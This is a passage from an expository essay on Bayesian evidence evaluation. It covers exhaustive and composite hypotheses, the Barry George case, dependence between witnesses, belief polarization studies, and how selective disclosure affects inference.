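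An advocate who can choose the rival hypothesis can exploit this. Fenton's other example is a raffle with 100 tickets, in which Joe holds numbers 3 and 99, and a reliable witness saw that the winning number was odd and in the nineties. The sighting raises Joe's chance of having won from 1/50 to 1/5, and the likelihood ratio for "Joe won" against "Joe lost" is 12.25. The organisers could instead propose that the winning number was between 95 and 97. The ratio against that rival is 0.75, so the same sighting seems to count against Joe.

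Statisticians have given courts conflicting advice on whether hypotheses must be exhaustive. Fenton points out that one Royal Statistical Society guide for lawyers and expert witnesses allows hypotheses that aren't, while an earlier guide in the same series contradicts it. A ratio between two selected hypotheses still compares those two correctly, but it is a mistake to report it as support for one of them without qualification. Fenton says this is the usual practice in the DNA reports he has read.

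### The particle in Barry George's pocket

The distinction mattered in the murder case of Jill Dando, a British television presenter shot outside her London home in April 1999. About a year later a forensic scientist, Robin Keeley, found a single particle of firearm discharge residue, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, in the coat pocket of a suspect, Barry George. At the trial Keeley described each innocent explanation for the particle as "most unlikely", and the jury convicted George. Nobody had told the jurors that such a particle was also very unlikely to be in the killer's pocket a year later.

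Keeley later estimated that the chance of finding one or a few particles was 1 in 100 if George had shot Dando and 1 in 100 if he had not. In *George v R* (2007) the Court of Appeal accepted that the particle was neutral, found that the jury had been misled about it at trial, and quashed the conviction. The jury at the retrial never heard about the particle and acquitted George.

Fenton's *Barry George case* (2013) summarizes a paper he wrote with Berger, Lagnado, Neil and Hsu, *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value*. They argue that the appeal relied on badly formulated hypotheses, and that the particle may have supported the prosecution after all. Their objection doesn't apply to Keeley's estimate, because George either shot Dando or did not. But the Forensic Science Service, in its report for the appeal, compared "Mr George is the man who shot Ms Dando" with "Mr George had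 nothing to do with the incident". Those hypotheses omit the possibility that George was an accomplice who handled the gun but didn't fire it.

The judgment also moves between the source of the particle and the question of the offence. Forensic scientists distinguish hypotheses about the source of a trace, about what someone did, and about whether that person committed the offence. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* explains that scientists can address the first two, while the third is for the judge or jury. The Court of Appeal described the particle as equally unlikely to have come from the murder weapon or from an innocent source, and concluded that there was an even chance of each. This is a claim about the source, and it doesn't make the particle neutral evidence about the offence.

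Suppose any coat like George's has a 1 in 100 chance of picking up a stray particle, and the killer's coat has a separate 1 in 100 chance of still holding one from the gun. The killer's coat then has a total chance of nearly 2 in 100 of holding a particle, so the likelihood ratio for George being the killer is about 2. If the chance of a stray particle stays the same, the ratio falls to 1 only if the killer's coat never keeps a particle from the gun. But then the particle in George's pocket must have been a stray, so there is no longer an even chance that it came from the gun. Even with a ratio of 2, that chance is one half only for someone already certain that George fired the gun.

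Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 is weak, raising a probability of 0.5 to 0.67. The jury at the first trial had reason to think the particle was much stronger evidence than that, so the court's reason for quashing the conviction still holds after the correction. Fenton accepts that the particle's value may have been overstated at the original trial, and takes no position on the case as a whole.

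### "Someone else did it" covers many stories

A critic can make any pair exhaustive by comparing a hypothesis with its negation, but a negation rarely predicts anything definite. "The employee is innocent" covers theft by a cleaner, theft by a colleague and much else. Such a hypothesis is called composite, and its likelihood is an average over the stories it covers:

P(E | innocence) = Σ P(story | innocence) × P(E | story).

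The weights in this average are priors. They say how plausible each story is if the employee is innocent.

Suppose new evidence shows that the money was still in the drawer at 6 p.m. The probability that the theft happened that late is 0.4 if the employee was the thief, 0.8 if a cleaner was, and 0.1 if a colleague was. Two critics accept these figures and the four earlier items of evidence, which left the probability of guilt at 0.336. They also agree that those items were equally probable whether the thief was a cleaner or a colleague. They disagree only about how likely it is that a cleaner was the thief if the employee is innocent.

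| | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the cleaner, given innocence | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Weight on a colleague, given innocence | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of an evening theft, given innocence | 0.275 | 0.625 |
| Likelihood ratio for guilt | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Probability of guilt afterwards | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Selection gap if someone withholds this item | −0.37 | 0.45 |

The first critic thinks a judge who hears about the timing should become more confident of guilt, and the second thinks the judge should become less confident. If someone had withheld the timing, the critics would also disagree about which side that helped. With the alibi receipt, the priors within innocence affected only the size of the selection gap, but here they determine its sign.

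Fenton and Neil (2021) argue in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* that the popular idea that a likelihood ratio requires no explicit prior fails when several hypotheses are involved. An expert who reports one likelihood ratio for a composite hypothesis has already chosen weights for its component hypotheses, even if the expert doesn't state them. This choice is often hidden in DNA evidence, where the usual rival hypothesis is that someone unrelated to the defendant left the sample, because the probability of a chance match with a stranger is easy to calculate. Fenton observes that a poor sample can give a ratio in the millions favoring the defendant over a stranger as the source, even when a close relative is a more likely source than the defendant.

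Even without choosing weights, a critic can bound the likelihood ratio, which must lie between the smallest and largest ratios for the individual stories. For the evening theft these are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the timing could favour either innocence or guilt, depending on the weights. If every innocent story had made an evening theft less probable than guilt did, the timing would have favoured guilt under any weighting, and only the strength of the evidence would have been in doubt. These bounds hold only if the critic has listed every story that deserves any weight.

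Listing the alternative hypotheses can be hard in practice. Fenton describes a case in which an expert compared soil on a suspect's car with soil from the crime scene, which was near the suspect's home, and with soil from a place 500 miles away. The nearby soil naturally matched better, but a proper test of "the soil came from somewhere else" would need samples from every other place the car might have been. Some experts instead sample several sites near the scene, which is far more informative but still doesn't cover all of those places.

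Splitting one story into several can also change the answer if people set their priors by counting stories. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* describes a Dutch trial in which a man accused of killing a woman said that a robber had done it. The trial court discussed guilt and robbery but did not mention a third possibility, that something else had happened. On appeal, the robbery story became two, one with a named robber and one with an unknown robber. Under the principle of indifference, which gives every story the same prior, the prior for guilt would have been 1/3 in the first court and 1/4 in the second. Both courts found the man guilty. The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 raises similar problems, since "a laboratory accident" and "natural spillover" each cover many stories.

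### Possibilities nobody listed

Leaving a possibility out of the model does more harm than weighting it badly, because conditioning on evidence cannot add it later. Conditioning only removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out, reweights the others by how probable they make the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Leaving the forgotten deposit out of the model can badly distort the result. Suppose someone finds a bank slip, dated the afternoon of the disappearance, for exactly the missing amount. If the money was stolen, the slip is a coincidence. Its probability is 0.002 if the employee was the thief, since the employee sometimes does the banking, and 0.0005 if someone else was. In a model that contains only these two possibilities, the slip is evidence of the employee's guilt with a likelihood ratio of 4, and it raises the probability of guilt from 0.336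 to 0.67.

Suppose the forgotten deposit has a prior of just 1%, the priors of the other two possibilities are reduced in proportion, and the slip has probability 0.9 if the accountant banked the money. The deposit's probability then rises to 0.90, and the employee's probability of guilt falls to 0.07. A judge who reasoned this way would have a processing gap of −3.35 against the shorter model. A critic using that model would accuse the judge of ignoring incriminating evidence, although the judge had thought of a better explanation.

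The shorter model gives the slip a probability of only about 0.001, which is a hint that something is wrong but not a reliable warning on its own. Any sufficiently detailed evidence is improbable, including the exact second at which the employee used a badge. The slip is suspicious because another explanation makes it much more probable, and we can see that only if we have already thought of that explanation.

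Neil and colleagues give a similar example in a fictional murder trial. After cross-examination, the probability of guilt in the prosecution's network is still 0.964, even though a cinema's video recording seems to show the accused elsewhere at the time. The defence's network explains the facts far better, and the probability drops to 0.0003 when the fact-finder weighs the two networks together. That figure assumes that one of the networks is right. Neil and colleagues warn that if neither is, the result could be "terribly misleading", and that Bayesian methods offer little help in repairing the networks.

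They suggest reserving some prior probability for a default model in which the case is "not proven", so that serious inconsistencies in the other models can increase its weight. Philosophers call the broader idea the catch-all hypothesis, a term associated with Abner Shimony. It is the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any list exhaustive, but someone must then say how probable the evidence is if something unspecified happened. The philosopher Wesley Salmon considered this question intractable for scientific theories, because answering it would require predicting the theories that future scientists will invent.

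In the bank slip example, the probability of guilt depends heavily on how likely the slip is under the catch-all. If a critic replaces the forgotten deposit with a catch-all that has the same 1% prior, the probability of guilt after the slip is 0.67 if the catch-all makes the slip impossible and 0.06 if it makes the slip certain. Salmon's remedy was to compare only the listed hypotheses, so that the catch-all cancels. This is legitimate, but it brings back the problem of Fred and his twin and gives no probability of guilt.

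Leonard Savage saw a related problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Nobody can describe the world in full detail before making a decision, so people reason about a small world that ignores most distinctions. Savage wanted the probabilities in a small world to agree with those that a more detailed description would give. He doubted that people would often be misled, but admitted that he had no practical test for whether the probabilities agreed.

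A small world that merges the cleaner and the colleague into "someone else" can be perfectly accurate if the likelihood it assigns to "someone else" is the correct average of their two likelihoods. Better averages can't fix a model that omits the forgotten deposit, because none of its possibilities includes the deposit.

Philosophers and economists who study growing awareness ask how people should revise their probabilities when they think of a new possibility. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one but keep the same ratios to one another. The bank slip calculation followed this rule by reducing the probability of each kind of theft by 1% to make room for the deposit.

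Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality doesn't always require you to keep the ratio between the probabilities of your old hypotheses when you become aware of a new one. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you, which you had never considered. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, so the old ratio changes. A defender of the rule could reply that you are reconsidering evidence you already had, the visit and the lie, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that there is no clear line between old commitments and new ones when awareness grows.

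Steele and Stefánsson add in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people can expect to think of new possibilities later and can take this into account when deciding now. A court that expects more explanations to emerge might, for example, prefer a verdict it can reverse. This helps with decisions, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, two people who started with the same model of the office theft could hear about the possible deposit and rationally disagree about how much it changes the odds between the employee and another thief.

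## How the pieces of evidence depend on one another

Two people can agree on the prior and the list of hypotheses and still disagree about how strong the combined evidence is. The original model of the office theft treated the two witnesses as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios, 10 by 10. Suppose instead that the second witness saw nothing and repeated what the first one said. The second witness would have done so whether or not the first was right, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying by 10 again counts the same testimony twice. The combined ratio for all four items falls from 50 to 5. The probability of guilt becomes 0.048 with a prior of 1/100, 0.357 with a prior of 1/10 and 0.833 with a prior of 1/2.

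Now suppose a judge hears all four items and says 0.85. A prior of 1/10 with independent witnesses gives 0.847, and a prior of 1/2 with the second witness repeating the first gives 0.833, so the judge's answer fits both models about equally well. A critic who starts at 1/10 and thinks the second witness was repeating the first will find a processing gap of 2.32 and call the judge overconfident, while one who starts at 1/2 and thinks the witnesses were independent will find a gap of −2.18 and call the same judge too cautious.

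### Witnesses who may have talked

Witnesses are rarely either fully independent or mere echoes. Suppose each would identify the employee with probability 0.8 if the employee is guilty and 0.08 if innocent, but there is some chance c that the second witness just repeats the first. Once the first witness has identified the employee, the likelihood ratio of the second identification is

(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.08).

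| Chance that the second witness repeats the first | Ratio for the second witness | Ratio for all four items | Guilt, prior 1/100 | Guilt, prior 1/10 | Guilt, prior 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 0.336 | 0.847 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 4.77 | 23.8 | 0.194 | 0.726 | 0.960 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 8.3 | 0.078 | 0.481 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.357 | 0.833 |

A one in ten chance of repetition is enough to halve the second witness's ratio, because independent witnesses seldom make the same mistake. If the employee is innocent, a second wrong identification therefore most likely comes from repetition.

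Knowing that each witness has a ratio of 10 also isn't enough to work out the effect of repetition. If each witness would identify the employee with probability 0.1 given guilt and 0.01 given innocence, each ratio taken alone is still 10, but a one in ten chance that the second witness repeats the first now cuts the second witness's ratio to 1.74. So a critic who lists only a likelihood ratio for each item hasn't yet specified a model.

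Witnesses' reports can depend on each other even if the witnesses never spoke. Suppose both recognized the employee's coat but not the employee's face. Say the probability that the thief wore that coat is 0.9 if the employee is guilty and 0.09 if the employee is innocent, perhaps because colleagues borrow it. Then no number of witnesses to the coat can multiply the odds of guilt by more than 10. More witnesses make it more certain that the thief wore the coat, but they don't help identify who was wearing it.

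Dependence can also strengthen evidence. If the second witness dislikes the first and tends to contradict him when in doubt, the chance of a second wrong identification might be 0.04 instead of 0.08, and the ratio for the second witness would rise to 20.

### Omitting an item that overlaps with others

The selection gap, −log LR(W given S), depends on how the withheld item W relates to the items shown, S. It doesn't depend on the prior for guilt when both hypotheses are simple. If a debater leaves out the second witness, the gap is −2.30 when the witnesses are independent and 0 when the second only repeats the first, because the judge then loses no information.

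The alibi receipt is more complicated. Its ratio of 0.1 was based on the assumption that the badge record made no difference. But if the record shows the employee's badge in the building throughout the lunch hour, an innocent employee was probably there too, and so was less likely to get a café receipt. A guilty employee who knew about the badge record might also have had a reason to obtain a false receipt.

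| Assumption about the receipt | Its probability given guilt and the items shown | Its probability given innocence and the items shown | Selection gap if omitted | Guilt on all four items, prior 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the badge record | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.336 |
| Less likely for an innocent employee who stayed in | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.716 |
| The same, and a guilty employee might fake it | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.910 |

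Under the last assumption, leaving out the receipt helped the employee. Two critics can agree on the prior, the hypotheses and the weight of the receipt considered alone, and still disagree about which side the omission helped.

If two witnesses talked to each other, that fact is itself evidence, and someone can withhold it. Suppose the second witness repeated the first, nobody told the judge, and the judge multiplied their two likelihood ratios of 10. The judge's log-odds are then too high by 2.30. If the reference model assigns a one in ten chance to unmentioned repetition, 0.74 of this error is a processing gap, because the judge should have allowed for the possibility, and the other 1.56 is a selection gap. If the reference model assumes independence until someone says otherwise, the whole 2.30 is a selection gap, so the judge did nothing wrong.

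### Which arrows make a difference

Some disputes about the arrows in a network have no effect on the posterior. In the office theft, an arrow runs from guilt to the first witness's identification. The prior probability of guilt is 0.01, and the probability of an identification is 0.8 if the suspect is guilty and 0.08 if not. Someone could reverse the arrow and give the identification a probability of 0.0872, and guilt a probability of 0.092 after an identification and 0.002 without one. The joint distribution and every posterior would stay the same, even though identifying a person doesn't make them a thief.

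Two networks are Markov equivalent when they encode the same conditional independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that this happens when the networks join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows from two others that are not themselves joined by an arrow. Any joint distribution that fits one of two equivalent networks also fits the other. If a critic objects only to the direction of an arrow, and reversing it gives an equivalent network, the objection gives no reason to reject the judge's posterior, though the critic may still dispute the probabilities.

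Other disputes about arrows matter a great deal. Suppose one witness is careful, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and another is careless, with a ratio of 2. If the careless witness copied the careful one, the arrows run from guilt to the careful witness and from there to the careless one, and the two reports together have a ratio of 10. If the careful witness copied the careless one, the witnesses swap places in the network and the combined ratio is 2. The two networks join different pairs of variables, so they aren't equivalent. With the badge record and the receipt included, all the evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 5 if the careless witness did the copying, and leaves them unchanged if the careful one did. A fact-finder who doesn't know who copied whom could average over both networks, but has to give each a weight.

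Even between equivalent networks, the direction of the arrows matters when someone asks what would happen after an intervention. Suppose half of all accused people have a skilled advocate, and courts convict 30% of those with one and 70% of those without. The defence shows a receipt in 80% of cases with a skilled advocate and 20% of the others, and once we know the advocate's skill, the receipt doesn't help us predict the verdict. Courts therefore convict in 38% of cases with a receipt and 62% of cases without one.

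Two networks fit these figures equally well. In one, skilled advocates are better at finding receipts and at winning, so arrows run from skill to both the receipt and the verdict. In the other, skilled advocates prefer clients who already have a receipt, so arrows run from the receipt to skill and from skill to the verdict. If someone gave every accused person a receipt at the outset, the conviction rate would stay at 50% under the first network but fall to 38% under the second.

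A graph alone can't settle how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) explains that a graph has no necessary connection with either probability or causation, so whoever draws one must also state how to read it. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) argues that researchers who draw causal conclusions from independences in observational data need to justify doing so more explicitly than they usually do.

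The selection gap compares two posteriors of the same reference model, so it doesn't require a causal reading. A charge of manipulation often does, because it usually includes the claim that this judge would have answered differently if shown the missing item. Comparing past judges who saw such items with those who didn't supports that claim only weakly, for the reason just given. A better test is to choose at random which judges see the item. With an AI judge, a critic can run the same system on the case with and without the item.

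### Ideal Bayesians who move apart

Psychologists call it belief polarization when two judges hear the same evidence and each becomes more confident of the view they started with. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that two ideal Bayesians can polarize in some problems but not others, depending on the problem's structure. Polarization is therefore not always a sign of bias, though people often take it as one, and Lee Ross and Craig Anderson were wrong to write in 1982 that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

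Two people agree on the variables, the arrows and all the conditional probabilities in a network. They can differ only in their priors for the root variables, which have no arrows leading into them. Every network contains a hypothesis H with two possible values and some data D, and most also contain a third variable V. Three of the eight networks examined can lead the two people to update in opposite directions, and the other five never can.

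In the five networks, every path from a root variable to the data (D) passes through the hypothesis (H). The simplest has a single arrow from H to D. Once H is fixed, a person's priors don't affect the probability of the data, so both people have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. This rules out divergence and also convergence, in which two people on opposite sides of a question both move toward the middle.

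In the other three networks, some path from a root variable reaches the data without passing through the hypothesis.

- The hypothesis and V each have an arrow to the data.
- V has an arrow to the hypothesis and another to the data.
- V has both of those arrows, and the hypothesis has an arrow to the data as well.

The first of these fits the alibi receipt if V is whether the employee is a careful planner. Suppose a guilty planner would have a fake receipt with probability 0.9, a guilty non-planner would have one with probability 0.05, and an innocent employee, planner or not, would have a receipt with probability 0.5. One judge starts with a probability of guilt of 1/2 and thinks the employee is 80% likely to be a planner. The receipt then has a likelihood ratio of 1.46 and raises this judge's probability of guilt to 0.59. Another judge starts at 1/10 and thinks the employee is only 10%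 likely to be a planner, so the ratio is 0.27 and the probability of guilt falls to 0.03. The judges agree on every conditional probability and neither has made a mistake, but they end up further apart in both probability and log-odds.

The second kind of network can produce divergence only if the third variable, V, has more than two values, as Jern, Chang and Kemp prove in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*. When V has only two values, the data favour the same value of V for everyone, and that value favours the same side of the hypothesis for everyone.

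The classification depends on which conditional probabilities the two people share as well as on the arrows. The network with arrows from V to both H and D can produce divergence and the chain from H to V to D cannot, even though the two are Markov equivalent and either can represent one person's beliefs. In the chain, the two people agree on the probability of each value of V given the hypothesis. In the other network, they agree on the probability of the hypothesis given V, but their different priors for V lead them to disagree about the probability of V given the hypothesis, and so about the likelihood ratio. A critic who wants to show that two judges shouldn't have moved apart therefore has to establish which conditional probabilities the judges shared.

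### What earlier experiments had found

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known polarization experiment in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Supporters came away more convinced that it deters, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. The experimenters accepted that people may reasonably trust a study less when it contradicts what they have good reason to believe. They thought people went wrong by then using the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it.

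Jern and colleagues offer two models in which that last step is correct. In the first, V is what most experts believe. Studies tend to find the truth when the experts are right, but when the experts are wrong, their bias makes either finding equally likely. Conflicting studies are therefore a sign that the experts are wrong. A supporter who thinks most experts doubt deterrence takes the conflict as evidence for deterrence, and an opponent who thinks most experts believe in it takes the conflict as evidence against it. In the second model, V is the strength of the effect on a four-point scale, and each study usually reports the true strength but is sometimes wrong. Somebody who finds a very weak effect implausible will assume that a study reporting one is wrong.

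Jern and colleagues also model a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, in which people read a story about church leaders concealing evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Strong believers became more certain of their faith and weaker believers less certain. In the model, V is a worldview that affects both whether someone believes and whether they expect a true faith to face frequent challenges. The probability tables they supply give these results for two imaginary people.

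| Experiment and third variable | First person, before and after | Second person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty, expert opinion | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| Death penalty, strength of effect | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Religious belief, worldview | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.18 → 0.14 |

The models don't explain everything in the data. Reading the unfavourable study second slightly strengthened the belief of death penalty supporters, while the model predicts that their belief should weaken. Lord and his colleagues reported no measure of variance, so this may be noise. In two later experiments, only people with strong initial views moved apart, which the models don't predict either. And nobody asked the original participants what they thought about expert opinion or biased researchers. Jern and colleagues claim only that these accounts are plausible and that the experiments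 can't rule them out. That is enough to show that we can't infer bias from divergence alone, but it gives no reason to think the participants reasoned as Bayesians.

In one example that Jern and colleagues discuss, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had participants act as judges in a case where a company sued an investor over a negative message on an online bulletin board. Participants who read that the investor was honest tended to side with him on all six disputed issues, including whether a bulletin board is legally more like a newspaper or a telephone. Holyoak and Simon thought a normative account would struggle to explain this. Jern and colleagues reply that the investor's honesty could be a common cause of everything he asserts, so learning that he is dishonest casts doubt on all of it.

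This works well for the investor's claims about his motives, which depend on his word. It is less convincing for the bulletin board comparison, which a judge can assess without relying on him. The judges would be at fault on that issue unless the reference model included an arrow to it from the investor's honesty.

### How often it happens, and whether people do it when they should

To find out whether divergence needs carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues filled in the three networks' probability tables at random, 20,000 times for each combination of network and sampling method. The two simulated people diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. The count includes any divergence in which both probabilities moved by more than 0.00001, so some may have been far too small to notice. Random tables also aren't a sample of the problems courts or debaters face.

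Their experiment with 417 online participants gave them more control over what people assumed. Participants saw a chart of how often patients with certain symptoms had each of four invented diseases, two in one class and two in another. They said which class the patient's disease belonged to and how confident they were, then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, the result for the favoured class named a common disease and the other result named a rare one, so an ideal Bayesian would dismiss the rare one and become more certain. In another, the pattern was reversed, so an ideal Bayesian would become less certain. In a control condition, the results named only the classes, so certainty should have stayed the same.

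Among participants who first had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain in the condition where they should have, compared with 22% in the control. In the condition where they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% in the control. When participants did not have to choose first, the differences from the control were in the same direction and still significant on one-tailed tests, but the most common response in the condition that called for more certainty was to become less certain (40%). People's priors influenced whether they became more or less certain, roughly as the theory predicts, but many still changed in the wrong direction.

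Under the same theory, some responses are irrational whatever the prior or network. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green.

### A climate message that backfired

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) fitted a network to people's responses instead of choosing the probabilities themselves. They recruited 325 people in the United States and 400 in Australia. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and others did not. They independently varied a second message, about a scientist's expertise, which made little difference. Everyone then answered questions about their acceptance of human-caused warming, trust in climate scientists, support for free markets and how much scientific agreement they thought there was.

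The message raised the average estimate of agreement from 57% to 91%. In Australia it increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong supporters of free markets, but in the United States it lowered acceptance in that group. The difference between countries was small and statistically fragile. The relevant interaction was significant for the share of climate trends that people attributed to humans (p = .042) but not quite for acceptance itself (p = .060).

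In Cook and Lewandowsky's network, support for free markets has arrows to acceptance and to trust, and both of those have arrows to the scientific consensus. Opposite updating is possible because a path runs from the root variable to the evidence through trust, bypassing the hypothesis. The important number in the fitted tables is the probability of a consensus if warming is not human-caused and scientists are untrustworthy, which is 0.84 for the American sample and 0.48 for the Australian one. They interpret the American figure as an expectation that scientists would manufacture a consensus, and they leave open whether that expectation could be rational.

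Expecting a manufactured consensus isn't enough to produce the backfire, however. If untrustworthy scientists would announce a consensus whether or not it was true, a distrustful person would learn nothing from the announcement. The fitted American tables instead give a consensus a probability of at most 0.04 if warming is human-caused and scientists are untrustworthy. At the extreme of free-market support, the message then lowers the probability of human-caused warming from 0.18 to less than 0.08. If that 0.04 were 0.84, the same message would raise it to 0.22. Interpreting the backfire as rational therefore requires assuming people believe that untrustworthy scientists would readily agree on a falsehood but almost never on the truth.

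Nobody asked the participants whether they believed this. The figure comes from a program that adjusted eight probabilities to best fit the individual participants' scores. The fit used people who hadn't seen the message to represent the earlier beliefs of those who had. A network that reproduces the pattern shows that some set of Bayesian beliefs would produce it, but people who simply resented the message could have given the same answers.

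## How the evidence was selected

Two people who agree on the prior, the hypotheses and the network can still draw different conclusions from the same true statement if they disagree about why they heard it. The selection model is the part of a reference model that deals with this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that style can also sway a judge. Selection can mislead even a judge who is immune to style.

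The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known example. A game-show contestant picks door 1 of three. A car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the other two doors hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Suppose the host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick, always reveals a goat, and chooses at random when he has a choice. He then opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1, and every time if it is behind door 2. The likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of door 2, so the contestant should switch and will win with probability 2/3. A contestant who only rules out door 3, ignoring how the host chose it, would give doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

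If the host opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, then once he opens it, the car is behind door 2 with probability 1/(1 + q). That probability is 1/2 if he opens door 3 whenever he can and 1 if he opens it only when he has to, even though the contestant learns in both cases that the car is not behind door 3.

The witnesses in the office theft raise the same problem. Suppose the accuser questioned ten colleagues, each of whom would independently identify the employee with probability 0.8 if the employee is guilty and 0.08 if innocent. The accuser then presents two who identified the employee and doesn't mention the other eight. If the accuser would have done this whenever at least two colleagues identified the employee, the judge was almost certain to hear two identifications if the employee is guilty, and had a 0.19 chance of hearing them if the employee is innocent.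 The two identifications together have a likelihood ratio of 5.3, rather than the 100 they would have if the accuser had questioned only those two colleagues. With the badge record and a prior of 1/100, the probability of guilt is therefore 0.21 rather than 0.835.

### When a judge can ignore selection

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, distinguish two spaces of possibilities. The naive space contains only the possible states of the world, such as the three positions of the car. The sophisticated space also includes what the speaker would say in each state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, provided its probabilities are right. Conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer only under a condition called coarsening at random, which Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin formulated in 1991. If U is the set of states compatible with a report, the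 condition is

P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′) for all states w and w′ in U that have non-zero probability.

In words, the report must be equally likely in every state it leaves open. When the host opens door 3, this requires q = 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the condition fails when he opens door 2. Grünwald and Halpern show that this is typical. If there are two possible reports and some states are compatible with both, the condition can't hold for both reports unless those shared states are certain or impossible.

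The condition is guaranteed to hold only if the possible reports never overlap, as when a judge asks a yes-or-no question and always gets a true answer. It also holds if someone picks a question without regard to the answer and then reports whatever the answer is, as when an investigator decides to check the badge records and reports what they show. It usually fails if a debater reads the records before deciding whether to mention them.

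It is hard to check from a transcript whether selection was harmless. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins that the condition puts no restriction on how often each report occurs, so a record of reports alone cannot refute it. They add that satisfying the condition can require giving probability zero to states that seemed possible beforehand, and that the condition then effectively fails. Still, counting a debater's statements usually won't show whether it hid evidence, so a critic who thinks it did will need to find some of that evidence or learn how the debater works.

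If nobody knows the selection rule, one option is to choose the prediction that minimizes expected loss under the worst possible rule. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who rolls a fair die and truthfully announces that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, when the only other possible announcement was {3, 4, 5, 6}. Naive conditioning gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. If the announcer tosses a coin to choose between the two sets whenever both are true, the correct probability is 1/6. Under a logarithmic score, the paper's worst-case prediction gives 1/3 to each of 1 and 2 and 1/6 to each of 3 and 4.

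This answer needs no assumption about the announcer, but it depends on how the predictor measures loss. In some similar games, logarithmic and squared error lead to different answers. The worst-case announcer tries to be as uninformative as possible, and van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are rare. A debater wants to win, which may require being very informative about half the facts.

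### What silence about the receipt means

When nobody produced the alibi receipt in the office theft, the reference model put guilt at 0.835 because it gave no weight to the silence. Such a receipt exists with probability 0.05 if the employee is guilty and 0.5 if innocent. If someone would disclose an existing receipt with probability d, whether or not the employee is guilty, the likelihood ratio of hearing nothing about a receipt is

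(1 − 0.05d) / (1 − 0.5d).

| Chance that someone would disclose an existing receipt | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of guilt, prior 1/100 | Processing gap of a judge who says 0.835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.835 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.868 | −0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 0.898 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.906 | −0.64 |

A judge who thinks that any receipt would stay hidden learns nothing from the silence and stays at 0.835. A judge who thinks the employee would certainly have produced a receipt takes the silence as evidence that there isn't one, and moves to 0.906. Both judges are Bayesian, and they agree about the prior and the receipt's significance. The answer on all the evidence is 0.336, so the judge who drew an inference from the silence ends up further from that answer.

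Even so, the inference is sound if employees with receipts always produce them. Across many such cases, 0.906 is then the calibrated answer and 0.835 is too low. But in this case a receipt existed and nobody showed it, which a judge with d = 1 considers impossible. A more careful judge would allow a small chance of a hidden receipt. For that judge the selection gap is about 2.9, compared with 2.30 for a judge who ignores the fact that no receipt was shown. The figure of 0.336 also assumes that hiding an existing receipt provides no further evidence about guilt. That assumption would be wrong if guilty employees were more afraid of questions about their receipts.

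### Why an interested party might show everything

Economists have tried to derive the disclosure rule from the parties' incentives. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that a seller may reveal everything about a product, even the faults the seller would like to hide. This argument, called unravelling, also applies to an accused employee.

Suppose the employee holds a log that fixes the probability of guilt at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the judge initially considers the five logs equally likely. If no employee ever showed a log, the judge would estimate the probability of guilt at 0.5, so employees with logs at 0.1 or 0.3 would do better to show them. The judge's estimate for silent employees would then rise to 0.7, the average of the remaining logs, so employees at 0.5 would show theirs too. That would raise the estimate to 0.8, which gives employees at 0.7 a reason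 to show theirs. Only employees at 0.9 have nothing to gain from showing their logs, so the judge can infer 0.9 when an employee stays silent.

The argument requires quite a lot:

- The judge knows that the employee has a log.
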